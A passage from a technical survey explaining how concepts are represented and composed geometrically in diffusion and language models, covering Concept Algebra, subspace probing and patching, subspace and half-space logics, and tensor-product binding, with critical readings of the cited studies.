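where ∇_y collects the slopes with respect to all the numbers that make up the image. The score is a function, with a different vector at every y, but each step of an edit needs only the vector at the current y. Wang and colleagues chose it as their representation of a prompt partly because the model computes it anyway, so they did not have to train anything.

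Now suppose that the style z affects one part of the image and the content w affects another. The probability of the image is then a product,

p(y | z, w) = p_Z(y | z) × p_W(y | w) × p₀(y)

where p₀ covers whatever neither attribute affects. If the concept distribution is also a product, averaging over styles changes only the p_Z factor and averaging over contents changes only the p_W factor, so the result is still a product. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes. Therefore

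s[Q_Z Q_W](y) = s_Z[Q_Z](y) + s_W[Q_W](y) + s₀(y)

For example, if a small change makes the style part of an image twice as probable and the content part three times as probable, the whole image becomes six times as probable, so its log-probability rises by log 6 = log 2 + log 3. Subtracting the score of a fixed baseline distribution removes s₀ and leaves the sum that arithmetic composability requires.

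The edit follows from this sum. The scores of "a portrait of a mathematician" and "Fauvism style" (Fauvism is a school of painting known for strong colours) each have a style part and a content part. We use one projection to take the content part of the mathematician score and the other to take the style part of the Fauvism score. This separation is exact if the content parts are orthogonal to the style subspace; otherwise, some of the Fauvism prompt's content comes along with its style.

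### Finding the subspace from prompts

Nobody can observe s_Z by itself, but subtraction gets around this. If two prompts differ in one attribute only, everything else in their scores cancels:

s["a woman"](y) − s["a man"](y) = s_Z[female](y) − s_Z[male](y)

The span of this difference is the sex subspace. For style, Wang and colleagues used prompts such as "a mathematician in Art Deco style" and "a mathematician in Impressionist style", with 28 styles listed by ChatGPT. They took each prompt's difference from one reference prompt and kept the main directions among these differences. Because the differences depend on y, the method computes a new P at every generation step, which makes it slow.

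An attribute with L values needs at most L − 1 dimensions, whatever mixture of values a prompt expresses. To see why, let q_l be the probability that the prompt gives to value l, and p_l(y) the factor p_Z(y | z) for that value. The average over values is Σ q_l p_l(y), and taking the slope of its logarithm gives

s_Z[Q_Z](y) = Σ π_l(y) s_Z[l](y), where π_l(y) = q_l p_l(y) / Σ_k q_k p_k(y)

The weights π_l(y) sum to 1, so every score is a weighted average of the L scores for single values. Subtracting the score of one reference value leaves a weighted sum of L − 1 differences. Two sexes (L = 2) therefore need one dimension and two prompts, and three colours (L = 3) need a plane, as they did for the centred averages of red, green and blue objects.

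There are far more than 28 artistic styles, but a style may combine simpler attributes, such as colour, brushstroke and texture. If these affect the image independently, their dimensions add. Five such attributes with four values each make 1,024 styles but need at most 5 × 3 = 15 dimensions. Wang and colleagues warn that these limits depend on the special structure of the score and may not hold for other representations.

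### Tests on generated images

To test Concept Algebra on unfamiliar combinations, Wang and colleagues paired seven styles with seven contents that rarely occur together, such as a nuclear power plant in a Baroque painting. They produced each of the 49 combinations in three ways. Direct prompting uses one prompt for both the content and the style. Concept composition, an earlier method, adds the unprojected score of the style to the score of the content. Concept Algebra replaces only the style part. Ten raters saw the three images in random order, next to one reference image for the style and one for the content, and ranked the three by how well they matched both.

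Raters preferred Concept Algebra in 47.6 per cent of cases, concept composition in 16.4 per cent and direct prompting in 16.2 per cent, and judged all three images bad in 19.8 per cent. The standard errors are about 2 percentage points, so chance does not explain the lead. However, the study doesn't fully isolate the effect of projection. In the Concept Algebra runs, Wang and colleagues used the unedited original prompt for the first 20 per cent of the steps to preserve the content, which may account for part of the advantage.

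Two other edits had different results because they combined distributions in different ways. When Wang and colleagues gave "a portrait of a mathematician" the sex component of "a person", the model generated both men and women. When they gave "a portrait of a nurse" the average of the sex components of "a male nurse" and "a female nurse", it generated androgynous figures. "A person" averages two probabilities, so each picture can show either sex. Averaging two scores corresponds to multiplying the probabilities and taking the square root, which favours pictures that fit both prompts. These are selected examples, with no count of how often the edits worked.

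### Causal separability

The sum depends on the assumption that the probability of the image splits into a product. Wang and colleagues call this causal separability. It requires that we can write the image as

Y = g(Y_Z, Y_W, ξ)

where Y_Z depends only on one attribute, Y_W depends only on the other, ξ depends on neither, and the function g is invertible. It must be possible, in other words, to generate the visual features of one attribute without knowing the value of the other. Causal separability also leads to the condition that Trager and colleagues found for CLIP. If colour and object are independent to begin with, and the probability of the image is a product of this kind, then they are still independent given the image.

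Sex and species violate causal separability. Male deer have antlers and men do not, so how an image shows sex depends on the species. Wang and colleagues estimated a sex subspace from the prompts "a buck on the grass" and "a doe on the grass". Using it to insert the sex component of "a man" into "a portrait of a nurse" did not make the nurse male.

The earlier arrangement of colours and shapes whose vectors do not add fails in the same way. It has the red cube at (1, 1), the blue cube at (−1, −1), the red sphere at (1, −1) and the blue sphere at (−1, 1). Recolouring a sphere moves it along the direction (1, −1), so if we estimate the colour subspace from spheres, P sends both cubes to (0, 0). Trying to give the red cube the colour of the blue cube then yields

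(I − P)(1, 1) + P(−1, −1) = (1, 1) + (0, 0) = (1, 1)

and the cube stays red. A subspace estimated from cubes would have turned it blue. Likewise, the sex subspace estimated from "a man" and "a woman" does work on portraits of people. When two attributes interact, an edit can therefore still succeed close to the examples that supplied P, and fail when we carry it over to new combinations.

### The same edit in a language model

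Text consists of discrete tokens, over which probability has no slope, so a language model has no score in this sense. Its output formula turns sums of vectors into products of token weights, but the factors need not correspond to separate attributes. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a language model's activations contain subspaces that allow such edits.

Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, studied the grammatical number of verbs. After "The kids", a model should continue with "walk" and not "walks". They took the vector h from which the model computes the next word, and the vector g of another context that calls for the desired number, and combined them as

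(I − P)h + Pg

where P projects onto the number subspace. This is the edit of Concept Algebra, applied to activations instead of scores. They, too, allow an attribute with L values L − 1 dimensions, so the distinction between singular and plural takes one. To find it they used LEACE, a 2023 method for erasing concepts that removes all linear correlation between vectors and labels in the data used to fit it.

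Correlations in ordinary text make such a subspace hard to evaluate. Suppose a model uses "go" 70 per cent of the time, always in the singular, and "walk" the other 30 per cent, always in the plural. Even after we remove the number direction, the choice of verb still carries all 0.88 bits of information about number. Removing that information would mean erasing the difference between going and walking. To break the correlation, Guerner and colleagues pair the number component of each vector with the remaining components of unrelated vectors, then measure how the model's predictions change.

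They report four ratios, each ideally equal to 1. Erasure is the share of information about grammatical number that is lost when the subspace is removed, and encapsulation is the share that remains when only the subspace is kept. Containment is high when the subspace holds little other information about the next word, and stability is the share of that other information that remains after the subspace is removed.

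| Attribute | Model | Erasure | Encapsulation | Containment | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English verbal number | GPT-2 large | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| English verbal number | Llama 2 7B | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| French grammatical gender | GPT-2 base (French) | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Judging by the containment and stability figures, these subspaces seem to leave other information mostly alone. This is the easier half of the task, since one dimension out of several hundred or more can hold little else. The subspaces were less successful at holding all the information about the attribute itself. The edit still controlled verbal number in both English models, which is causal evidence for that attribute, but it did not control grammatical gender in the French model. GPT-2 and Llama 2 are both old models now.

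### How the choice of estimator affects the subspace

An edit can also fail because a model stores the same information in more than one place. Suppose we give the colour-and-shape vectors a third coordinate that repeats the colour, so that the red cube is (1, 1, 1). The first coordinate alone identifies the colour, but editing only that coordinate gives (−1, 1, 1), which is blue in the first coordinate and red in the third, and later layers may read either.

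Naowarat and colleagues use four linear-probe measures that can detect such problems. Retention is how accurately a probe can read an attribute inside its subspace, and leakage is how accurately a probe can read it outside. Purity is high when probes inside the subspace fail to read a second attribute. They define interference more narrowly than usual, as the error in reading the second attribute after removing the subspace of the first. In the example with a repeated colour, the first coordinate has perfect retention and the worst possible leakage.

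The two distinct gender subspaces in BERT came from embeddings of short biographies, one through the weights of an ordinary linear classifier and the other through LEACE. The same methods gave subspaces for profession, which had 28 values. Retention was excellent for both attributes, but the classifier's subspaces left a lot of information about them outside, while LEACE's left almost none. With either method, removing the gender subspace did not make profession harder to read. But gender was partly readable from the profession subspaces, and removing the LEACE profession subspace made gender harder to read from what remained. So editing one attribute can leave another intact even when editing the second would affect the first, especially if their subspaces differ in size.

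Another test used HuBERT, a speech model, with the sound being spoken and the speaker's identity as the attributes. LEACE guarantees zero leakage only on the data used to fit it, and it leaked substantially on new recordings. For speaker identity, a subspace estimated from 40 speakers did poorly on 40 others. Estimating it from 1,172 speakers while keeping the subspace at 40 dimensions helped only a little. Raising the number of dimensions to as many as 700 steadily improved retention and reduced leakage, but brought more information about speech sounds into the subspace. The limit of L − 1 dimensions assumes a fixed list of values, which speaker identity doesn't have.

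All these results come from probes and are therefore correlational.

*Beyond Language* (2026) estimates a subspace by averaging each of 18 concepts over all the surface forms that express it, then applying PCA to the averages. It studies five models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 3.1 8B. After centring, the 18 averages span at most 17 dimensions, which is again L − 1. To test the subspace, the paper replaces only a representation's component in that subspace with the component from a different surface form of the same concept.

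### Word analogies inside a subspace

The best-known vector arithmetic, "king" minus "man" plus "woman", uses whole vectors rather than a subspace. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, found that it works only moderately well on the activations of Llama 2 7B, and suspected that irrelevant information was the cause. For example, the vector for "Athens" contains the word's spelling as well as its meaning. In "Athens − Greece + China", the meanings may combine to give Beijing, but the spellings do not combine to give the spelling of "Beijing".

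To separate the two kinds of information, Feucht and colleagues used attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from earlier positions to the current one. Earlier work had identified "concept induction" heads, which copy a word's meaning, and "token induction" heads, which copy its exact tokens. The product of two weight matrices in each head determines what the head extracts from a vector. The researchers added up these products for the top 80 concept heads to get a single matrix, the concept lens, and did the same with the token heads. They then multiplied each word's vector by a lens before doing the arithmetic, and checked whether the nearest vector to the result, among all the words in the task, belonged to the right answer.

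The arithmetic was 80 per cent accurate with the concept lens and 47 per cent accurate on raw activations. For capital cities, it was as accurate as the model was when given five examples in its prompt. The token lens did better on changes of spelling, such as "coding − code + dance = dancing". Either lens could make nouns plural, but only the token lens could make verbs plural, perhaps because verb agreement has little to do with meaning. Another baseline, the sum of the matrices of all attention heads, was less accurate on most tasks, though not on comparatives ("bigger"), superlatives or adverbs.

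With 80 heads, the lens matrices have full rank, so neither lens is strictly a projection onto a subspace. Feucht and colleagues therefore kept only the 256 strongest of 4,096 dimensions, and accuracy did not fall.

Some relations cannot work this way in any subspace. For opposites, "possible − impossible" would have to equal "impossible − possible", which is true only if the two words have the same vector. The relation between a word and its first letter is many-to-one, so "remember − R" would have to equal "rabbit − R", which again would give two different words the same vector.

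These results are correlational because Feucht and colleagues compared the vectors with each other and did not put the computed vector back into the model. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) describes earlier experiments that come closer to what the model does. In those experiments, adding the embedding of "Poland" or "China" to a vector for the function "get capital" produced the correct capital as the answer.

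### Is in-context learning vector arithmetic?

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without further training. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*, tested whether the vector of an answer in such a prompt is a weighted sum of other vectors. Their prompts contained five pairs, such as countries and capitals, followed by a question. They used six tasks and six models with 6 to 32 billion parameters. They reduced the activations to 30 principal components and, for each component and layer, fitted

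a = αq + βs + γ

where a, q and s are the coordinates of the answer, the question word and the separator between them. The fit is perfect when R² is 1 and useless when it is 0.

The three best fits for each model and task had an average R² between 0.65 and 0.99. It fell to 0.02 or less when Lee and Vijayan shuffled the answers, and to 0.09 or less when they replaced the answers with neutral tokens from the same prompt. The result is correlational, and each fit predicts only one coordinate of the answer's vector, which is not enough to identify the answer.

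They then ran a causal test on four of the models. In five layers, they either doubled the last separator's coordinates on the three best-fitting components or made an equally large change on the three worst-fitting ones. The table shows how often the answer changed, as a percentage, with the best-fitting components first.

| Model | Person and sport | Country and capital | Product and company |
|---|---|---|---|
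| Pythia 12B | 100 / 10 | 100 / 25 | 100 / 16 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 100 / 9 | 96 / 8 | 100 / 18 |
| GPT-J 6B | 98 / 12 | 99 / 1 | 100 / 8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70 / 2 | 72 / 0 | 9 / 6 |

Lee and Vijayan write that changing the worst-fitting components did not alter answers, but their figures show changes in up to 25 per cent of them. Gemma's answers about products hardly depended on either the worst-fitting or the best-fitting components. The other results show that the best-fitting components affect the output. They don't show that the model finds the answer by adding q and s, because any changed answer counts, including a nonsensical one.

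### Transplanting a concept subspace

Different interventions answer different causal questions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses steering to test whether a direction affects the output at all, a method called distributed alignment search to find how few dimensions carry the effect, and erasure to test whether a subspace is necessary. Activation patching tests whether a subspace is enough to restore a behaviour. The experimenter runs the model once on a clean prompt and once on a corrupted one, for instance with mismatched examples, and during the corrupted run inserts part of the clean activation:

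h_patched = h_corrupted + P(h_clean − h_corrupted) = (I − P)h_corrupted + P h_clean

This is the edit of Concept Algebra once more, with the corrupted run as the original and the clean run as the new vector.

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) begins with a simple model of in-context learning as linear regression. Inputs have d coordinates, but after a suitable rotation, all the tasks in a family depend on the same r of them. The paper proves that the prediction splits into a regression on those r coordinates and a leakage term, which arises when the irrelevant coordinates happen to correlate with the relevant ones in the examples. The theorem doesn't apply to transformers, but it suggests that a transformer might also keep task information in a small subspace.

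The test used Llama 3 8B and prompts whose examples all show the same factual relation. Patching a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions, out of 4,096, restored 78.8 per cent of the accuracy lost through corruption, while patching all the remaining dimensions restored none. Inserting the component for a different relation moved the predictions towards that relation, but random subspaces of the same size and subspaces for other tasks had little effect. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5 7B and in a task with rules across languages.

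This is causal evidence that the subspace carries information about the task, though Tang and colleagues do not claim that it is the whole mechanism. They cite a warning that patching a subspace can steer a model even if the model does not normally use that subspace, so they included many controls.

*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, on a reverse dictionary task. The model sees descriptions paired with words and must then name the object that a new description refers to, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". With 24 examples, it named 88 per cent of the objects correctly. Xu and colleagues looked for a subspace in which the relations between 1,854 objects stay the same from the middle layers to the late ones, and then patched it.

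They measured how much of the correct word's lost log-probability patching restored. At the best layer, it restored 90.9 per cent after they corrupted the descriptions in the examples, 87.8 per cent after they corrupted the words, and 98.2 per cent after they corrupted the new description. Random subspaces of the same size restored far less. Keeping only the subspace and deleting the rest of the activation hardly affected performance except in the final layers. Deleting the subspace lowered the log-probability of the correct word by more than 1 in the most sensitive layers, which with natural logarithms means its probability fell by more than 63 per cent. But performance did not collapse, so the model must have some of the information elsewhere, as with the repeated colour above. The effects were weaker in smaller models.

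Xu and colleagues computed the difference between two objects' vectors within the subspace, in a prompt with one set of examples. They rotated this difference to match the subspace of a prompt with different examples, using a rotation fitted on other objects, and added it to the vector of one of the two objects in that prompt. This shifted the prediction towards the other object almost as strongly as a difference taken from the same prompt, and far more strongly than a random subspace did. This is causal evidence that the relation between two concepts carries over to new contexts. But the score compares only the probabilities of the two words, so it doesn't show whether the edit changed anything else. The edit also replaces a whole object, such as the moon, whereas Concept Algebra changes one attribute of an object and keeps the others.

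## Can subspaces and half-spaces express "and", "or" and "not"?

Concept Algebra can replace red with blue because "blue" names a definite value. "Not red" and "red or blue" don't, so they need separate operations, which addition can't supply. Suppose "and" is addition, so red plus cube is the red cube, and "not" reverses a vector's sign, so −red is blue in the example with two colours and two shapes. In ordinary logic, "A or B" means the same as "not (not A and not B)". In vectors, this is −(−A − B), which equals A + B, so "red or cube" gets the same vector as "red and cube". Negation also fails for combinations. "Not a red cube" should cover a blue cube, a red sphere and a blue sphere, but −(1, 1) is (−1, −1), which is only the blue sphere.

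*Compositional Operators in Distributional Semantics* (2014) compares addition to a union of features, because the sum includes what each vector contributes. It compares pointwise multiplication, which multiplies matching coordinates, to an intersection, because a feature that is zero in either vector is also zero in the product. But pointwise multiplication depends on the choice of axes, so rotating all the vectors can change which features remain.

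### Concepts as subspaces

One alternative is to represent each concept by a whole subspace. "A and B" is then the intersection of the two subspaces. "A or B" is the span of their union, the smallest subspace that contains both. "Not A" is the orthogonal complement of A, the set of all vectors orthogonal to A. Birkhoff and von Neumann analysed this system in 1936 for quantum mechanics, so it became known as quantum logic. Widdows, Kitto and Cohen (2021), in *Quantum Mathematics in Artificial Intelligence*, point out that Grassmann had discussed the same operations in the 1860s, outside physics.

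Unlike the colour subspace in Concept Algebra, the subspace for "red" has to contain the vectors of red things. If the subspace for "red" is only the line through the vector for red, (1, 0), and the subspace for "cube" is only the line through the vector for cube, (0, 1), they intersect only at the origin. The red cube, (1, 1), lies in their span, so this logic classifies it as "red or cube" but not as "red and cube".

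Widdows (2003), in *Orthogonal Negation in Vector Spaces for Modelling Word-Meanings and Document Retrieval*, applied the orthogonal complement to search queries. The vector for "suit" mixes the word's legal and clothing senses, because it comes from texts that use both. To search for "suit NOT lawsuit", the method keeps only the part of the vector for "suit" that is orthogonal to the vector for "lawsuit":

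a NOT b = a − ((a · b)/(b · b)) b

This is (I − P)a, where P projects onto the line through b, so it is the half of the Concept Algebra edit that removes the old value. Excluding every document that contains the word "lawsuit" would still leave documents about legal disputes. Projection also lowers the scores of those documents, because related words have similar vectors. Widdows and colleagues report that projection reduced the occurrence of synonyms and neighbours of the unwanted word by up to 76 per cent compared with standard Boolean methods.

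Lewis (2020) objects that if a word is a vector and its negation is the orthogonal complement, which is a subspace, the two are different kinds of thing. Representing every concept by a subspace answers this objection, but a concept and its negation can still differ greatly in dimension. In a 1,000-dimensional space, for example, the complement of a line has 999 dimensions.

"Or" also differs from the everyday word, because the span of two lines is a plane, most of which lies on neither line. Widdows and colleagues give two examples. A city "70 or 80 miles" away may well be 74 miles away, but if buses leave "at 9am or 11am", nobody expects one at 10am. The span suits the first "or" better than the second.

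### Why the distributive law fails

In ordinary logic, "A and (B or C)" is equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and C)". This is the distributive law, and subspaces violate it. Let A, B and C be three distinct lines through the origin of a plane. "B or C" is the whole plane, so "A and (B or C)" is A. But A intersects each of B and C only at the origin, so "(A and B) or (A and C)" is the origin.

The centred averages of three equally distant colours form this arrangement. In subspace logic, "red and (green or blue)" is therefore red, even though an object with only one colour can't be red and also green or blue. The result is worse with only red and blue, because their vectors are opposite and span the same line, which makes them the same concept.

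The law does hold if every concept is the span of directions from a single orthogonal set. For example, red, green and blue would each have their own axis, and the three operations would act on sets of axes as they do in ordinary logic. However, a space has only as many orthogonal axes as dimensions, so this arrangement rules out superposition.

### Training a model to produce subspaces

Moreira, Marinho and colleagues (2026), in *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings*, trained models to represent each word or sentence by a subspace of a space with 64 or 128 dimensions. The model produces a set of vectors for each concept, which form the columns of a matrix X, and their span is the concept's subspace. The projection onto it is

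P = X(XᵀX)⁺Xᵀ

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists even when the vectors are not independent. The trace of P, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, equals the dimension of the subspace.

A broad concept should have a large subspace that includes the subspaces of narrower concepts. The inclusion score measures how far this holds:

inclusion of i in j = Tr(PᵢPⱼ) / Tr(Pᵢ)

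The inclusion of subspace i in subspace j equals 1 when i lies inside j. If "dog" is a line inside a plane for "animal", the inclusion of dog in animal is 1/1 = 1, while the inclusion of animal in dog is 1/2. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot show this difference.

Training adjusts a model in small steps, but the dimension of a subspace can only change by whole numbers. Moreira and colleagues therefore replace the pseudoinverse with (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹. The resulting soft projection multiplies each direction by σ²/(σ² + λ), where σ is the direction's strength in X, while an exact projection either keeps a direction completely or drops it. With λ = 0.2, the value they used for WordNet, a direction of strength 1 keeps 83 per cent of its length, and one of strength 0.1 keeps about 5 per cent.

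Moreira and colleagues compute "not" as I − P and "and" as the product PᵢPⱼ. Even with exact projections, the product gives the intersection only if the projections give the same result in either order. Two lines 60 degrees apart meet only at the origin, but the product maps a vector on the second line to a vector half as long on the first. Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that their operations only approximate logic.

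The training data determine which subspaces include which others. Some of the data came from WordNet, a database that arranges word senses in a hierarchy from general to specific. In one task, training made related concepts overlap more than unrelated ones. In another, it directly raised the inclusion score for true pairs, such as dog and animal, and lowered it for false ones. For sentences, Moreira and colleagues took two small text encoders, with 23 and 109 million parameters, and gave each a component that outputs subspaces. They trained these models on SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Training pushed the inclusion score towards 1 for entailment and towards 0 for contradiction. The results show that a model can learn this structure when trained to, but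 they don't show that ordinary language models already have it.

Moreira and colleagues used the trained subspaces to reconstruct WordNet's noun hierarchy and reached a mean average precision of 98.6 per cent, compared with 95.1 per cent for ordinary vectors. A score of 100 per cent means that every true link ranks above all false ones. But the test used the same links as training, and the subspace method gave each noun a matrix of 128 × 128 adjustable numbers, while an ordinary vector has 128.

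Predicting links absent from training is a harder test. The models trained on the direct links, such as from dog to its immediate category, and on a varying share of the indirect ones. With 10 per cent of the indirect links, subspaces had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 94.3, compared with 89.4 for the best competing method. With 50 per cent, subspaces scored 95.5, below the best competitor's 97.0. The learned subspaces also agreed better than earlier methods with human ratings of how far one noun is a type of another, with a correlation of 0.683 compared with 0.590. The larger encoder judged whether one sentence entails another with 91.9 per cent accuracy using subspaces and 91.7 per cent using ordinary vectors.

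Moreira and colleagues then combined hypotheses that the models had seen only one at a time. For example, if children are eating sandwiches on a picnic blanket, then people are eating and are not sitting directly on the grass. They built 600 such cases from 150 premises. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the sentences, and the researchers checked them by hand. The table shows how often an entailed combination scores higher than a contradicted one, as a percentage, so chance is 50. The ranges in the table cover different encoders and sizes. The vector method averages two vectors for "and" and subtracts one from the other for "and not". The box method represents each sentence by a range of values on every coordinate.

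| Representation | "A and B" | "A and not B" |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors | 82.9–91.2 | 48.6–68.7 |
| Boxes | 90.0–91.5 | none available |
| Subspaces | 94.7–96.6 | 90.5–95.8 |

The large gap on negation arises from how each method computes it. Because Tr(P(I − Q)) = Tr(P) − Tr(PQ), the inclusion of a premise in "not B" is always 1 minus its inclusion in B. Training on contradictions had already given contradicted hypotheses low scores, so their negations automatically get high ones. One could do the same with a vector classifier by subtracting its probability from 1, but Moreira and colleagues subtracted the vectors instead. The comparison therefore shows that subtracting vectors is a poor form of negation, but not that negation requires subspaces. The researchers also applied the operations to the encoders' output, so the encoders never had to interpret the words "and" and "not" in these combinations.

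### Formal concept analysis

The second geometry uses half-spaces. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, such as the part of a plane to the right of a line. Formal concept analysis helps explain how half-spaces can represent concepts. This mathematical theory defines concepts by a table of objects and attributes, which are properties that each object either has or lacks.

| | Has feathers | Lays eggs | Flies | Has gills |
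|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Penguin | yes | yes | no | no |
| Salmon | no | yes | no | yes |
| Bat | no | no | yes | no |

A formal concept consists of a set of objects and a set of properties. The set of objects must contain everything that has all the properties, and the set of properties must contain everything that all the objects share. For example, the sparrow and the penguin form a concept with "has feathers" and "lays eggs". The sparrow and the salmon do not form a concept by themselves, because the only property they share is laying eggs, and the penguin also lays eggs.

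One concept lies below another if its objects are a subset of the other's. In this order, any two concepts have a meet, which is the largest concept below both, and a join, which is the smallest concept above both. An ordered set in which every pair has a meet and a join is called a lattice. The meet corresponds to "and". For example, the meet of birds (sparrow and penguin) and flying animals (sparrow and bat) is the sparrow.

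The join corresponds to "or", but it can contain more than the union of the two sets. In this table, the only flying bird is the sparrow and the only fish is the salmon, so the union of flying birds and fish contains two animals. The join has to be a concept that the table can define, and the smallest one that contains both is the egg-laying animals, which also include the penguin.

This breaks the distributive law again. "Birds and (flying birds or fish)" gives the sparrow and the penguin, while "(birds and flying birds) or (birds and fish)" gives only the sparrow. As with subspaces, "or" has added something that was in neither of its inputs, in this case the penguin.

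### The Lattice Representation Hypothesis

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* proposes that a language model's embeddings contain such a table in geometric form. *From Tokens to Lattices* (Xiong, 2025) had earlier looked for lattices in masked language models, which learn by filling in missing words. Its method did not rely on human-defined concepts.

Under the new hypothesis, each property m has a direction d and a threshold τ, and an object with vector v has the property when

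v · d ≥ τ

Each property therefore corresponds to a half-space, and a concept is the region where the half-spaces of all its properties overlap. In the colour-and-shape example, red is the right half of the plane, cube is the upper half, and "red cube" is the upper right quarter, which contains (1, 1). Shifting all the objects by (5, 5) changes both thresholds from 0 to 5, and subtracting (5, 5) changes them back. The paper proves that a single shift can always bring all the thresholds to zero if no direction is a weighted sum of the others.

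The meet of two concepts imposes the conditions of both. The join keeps only the conditions they share, so the join of "red cube" and "red sphere" is "red". "Red cube" and "blue sphere" share no conditions, so their join is the whole plane, which also contains the blue cube and the red sphere.

The paper's main theorem states that directions and thresholds of this kind always produce a concept lattice. This is a standard result of formal concept analysis and holds for any table, including one produced by random directions. Experiments can test the hypothesis only by checking whether the table derived from the model's vectors matches what is true of the objects.

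### Tests on WordNet

The paper tests this on five parts of WordNet, ranging in size from 1,009 events to 7,704 plants. WordNet doesn't list properties, so GPT-4o selected 60 to 184 properties for each part and labelled which objects had them. Each object's vector is an average over its WordNet names. The method then uses labelled examples to fit the direction that best separates objects with a property from those without it, and puts the threshold midway between the two groups' average positions.

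A second test uses these directions to predict WordNet's hierarchy. Each concept gets a profile π, which lists how far it extends along each property's direction. The inclusion of A in B is then a weighted average over the properties m,

Σ log(1 + exp π_B(m)) × σ(π_A(m)) / Σ log(1 + exp π_B(m))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The score is high when A has the properties that are prominent in B. The table shows F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B, with the fitted directions first, then a baseline that uses averages, then random directions.

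| Part of WordNet | Properties | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 82.5 / 63.7 / 45.3 | 77.1 / 66.7 / 47.3 |
| Plants | 82.4 / 63.3 / 47.3 | 70.4 / 63.8 / 47.6 |
| Food | 80.1 / 68.1 / 46.4 | 75.4 / 55.7 / 33.3 |
| Events | 71.5 / 63.9 / 48.6 | 68.3 / 59.1 / 50.2 |
| Cognition | 75.0 / 68.4 / 50.1 | 69.6 / 56.8 / 49.8 |

Gemma 7B gave similar results. Mistral 7B did about as well on properties but less well on the hierarchy. On plants, its fitted directions scored 57.1, while the averages scored 60.5. Among Llama 3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the larger ones did better mainly on events and cognition.

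These scores show that many properties are linearly readable and carry information about the hierarchy. The evidence for meet and join is weaker. The paper ranked candidates for the meet and join of 200 concept pairs from each part of WordNet and reports that its method beat both baselines. But for each property, the printed formulas assign the smaller of the two concepts' values to the meet and the larger to the join, which contradicts the definitions. Birds have feathers and lay eggs, and flying animals fly, so their meet should have all three properties, but taking the smaller value leaves it with none.

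The published examples are also mixed. The join of dog and wolf gives "predator", "canine" and "mammal", which fit both animals, but also "pet". The meet of horse and zebra gives "horse", "pony", "stallion" and "mare". These words all describe horses, but a true meet would contain only animals that are both horses and zebras.

### How the two geometries compare

Half-spaces fit additive composition better than subspaces do. The sum of the vectors for red and cube satisfies both half-space conditions, and red and blue can lie on opposite sides of one boundary. A subspace contains the negative of each of its vectors, so it can't separate red from blue this way.

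Subspaces are better suited to negation, because the complement of a subspace is always another subspace. The opposite of a half-space is also a half-space (apart from its boundary), but "not a red cube" covers three quarters of the plane, and no intersection of half-spaces has that shape. The Lattice Representation Hypothesis mentions negation only as a possible way to steer a model, by moving a vector across a threshold, but doesn't test it. The half-space model also assumes that each property has one direction, which the paper acknowledges may not be true of cyclic concepts such as the months.

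Moreira and colleagues trained their encoders to have this structure. The WordNet experiments are better evidence about what language models contain, because they used models that nobody had trained to form a lattice. But GPT-4o's labels determined which directions the method looked for, and the tests read the vectors without intervening on them. The fitted directions clearly beat random ones at reading properties. This comparison matters because Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, obtained results with random directions similar to those behind an earlier account of concept hierarchies. None of these experiments tested whether a language model itself computes a meet or a join when it reads "and" or "or".

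## How does a representation record which property belongs to which thing?

The representation of a scene with two objects has to record which colour goes with which shape. Researchers call this the binding problem. It does not arise when the scene contains only a red cube.

### What a sum loses

Suppose a model represents a scene by adding the vectors of its objects. With the colour-and-shape vectors, a red cube and a blue sphere give

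(1, 1) + (−1, −1) = (0, 0)

and a blue cube and a red sphere give

(−1, 1) + (1, −1) = (0, 0)

Adding dimensions would not distinguish the two scenes. If each object is the sum of its colour and shape vectors, and each scene is the sum of its objects, both scenes equal red + blue + cube + sphere, whatever those four vectors are.

The earlier arrangement that violated additive composition, with each object at (c, c × s) for colour c and shape s, gives the two scenes different sums. The first adds up to (1, 1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 2), and the second to (−1, −1) + (1, −1) = (0, −2). The sums differ because of the product c × s, which also made it harder to edit one attribute at a time.

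### Tensor products

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, made such products into a general method. He began this work as a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, two critics of neural networks. The tensor product of two vectors v and w can be written as a table with a row for each coordinate of v and a column for each coordinate of w, where each cell holds the product of its two coordinates. For red, (1, 0), and cube, (0, 1), the only nonzero cell is where the colour coordinate meets the shape coordinate. We represent a scene by adding the tables of its objects.

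| Scene | Cube's contribution | Sphere's contribution | Colour-by-shape cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube and blue sphere | 1 × 1 = 1 | (−1) × (−1) = 1 | +2 |
| Blue cube and red sphere | (−1) × 1 = −1 | 1 × (−1) = −1 | −2 |

To find the colour of the cube, we multiply the table by the vector for cube. This weights each colour by the dot product of its shape's vector with the cube vector. In the first scene the result is red × 1 + blue × (−1) = (2, 0), which points towards red, and in the second it is (−2, 0), which points towards blue. If the scene contains only a blue sphere, the method wrongly gives the colour of the cube as blue × (−1) = (1, 0), which is red, because cube and sphere are opposite vectors. The answers are exact if the shape vectors are orthogonal unit vectors.

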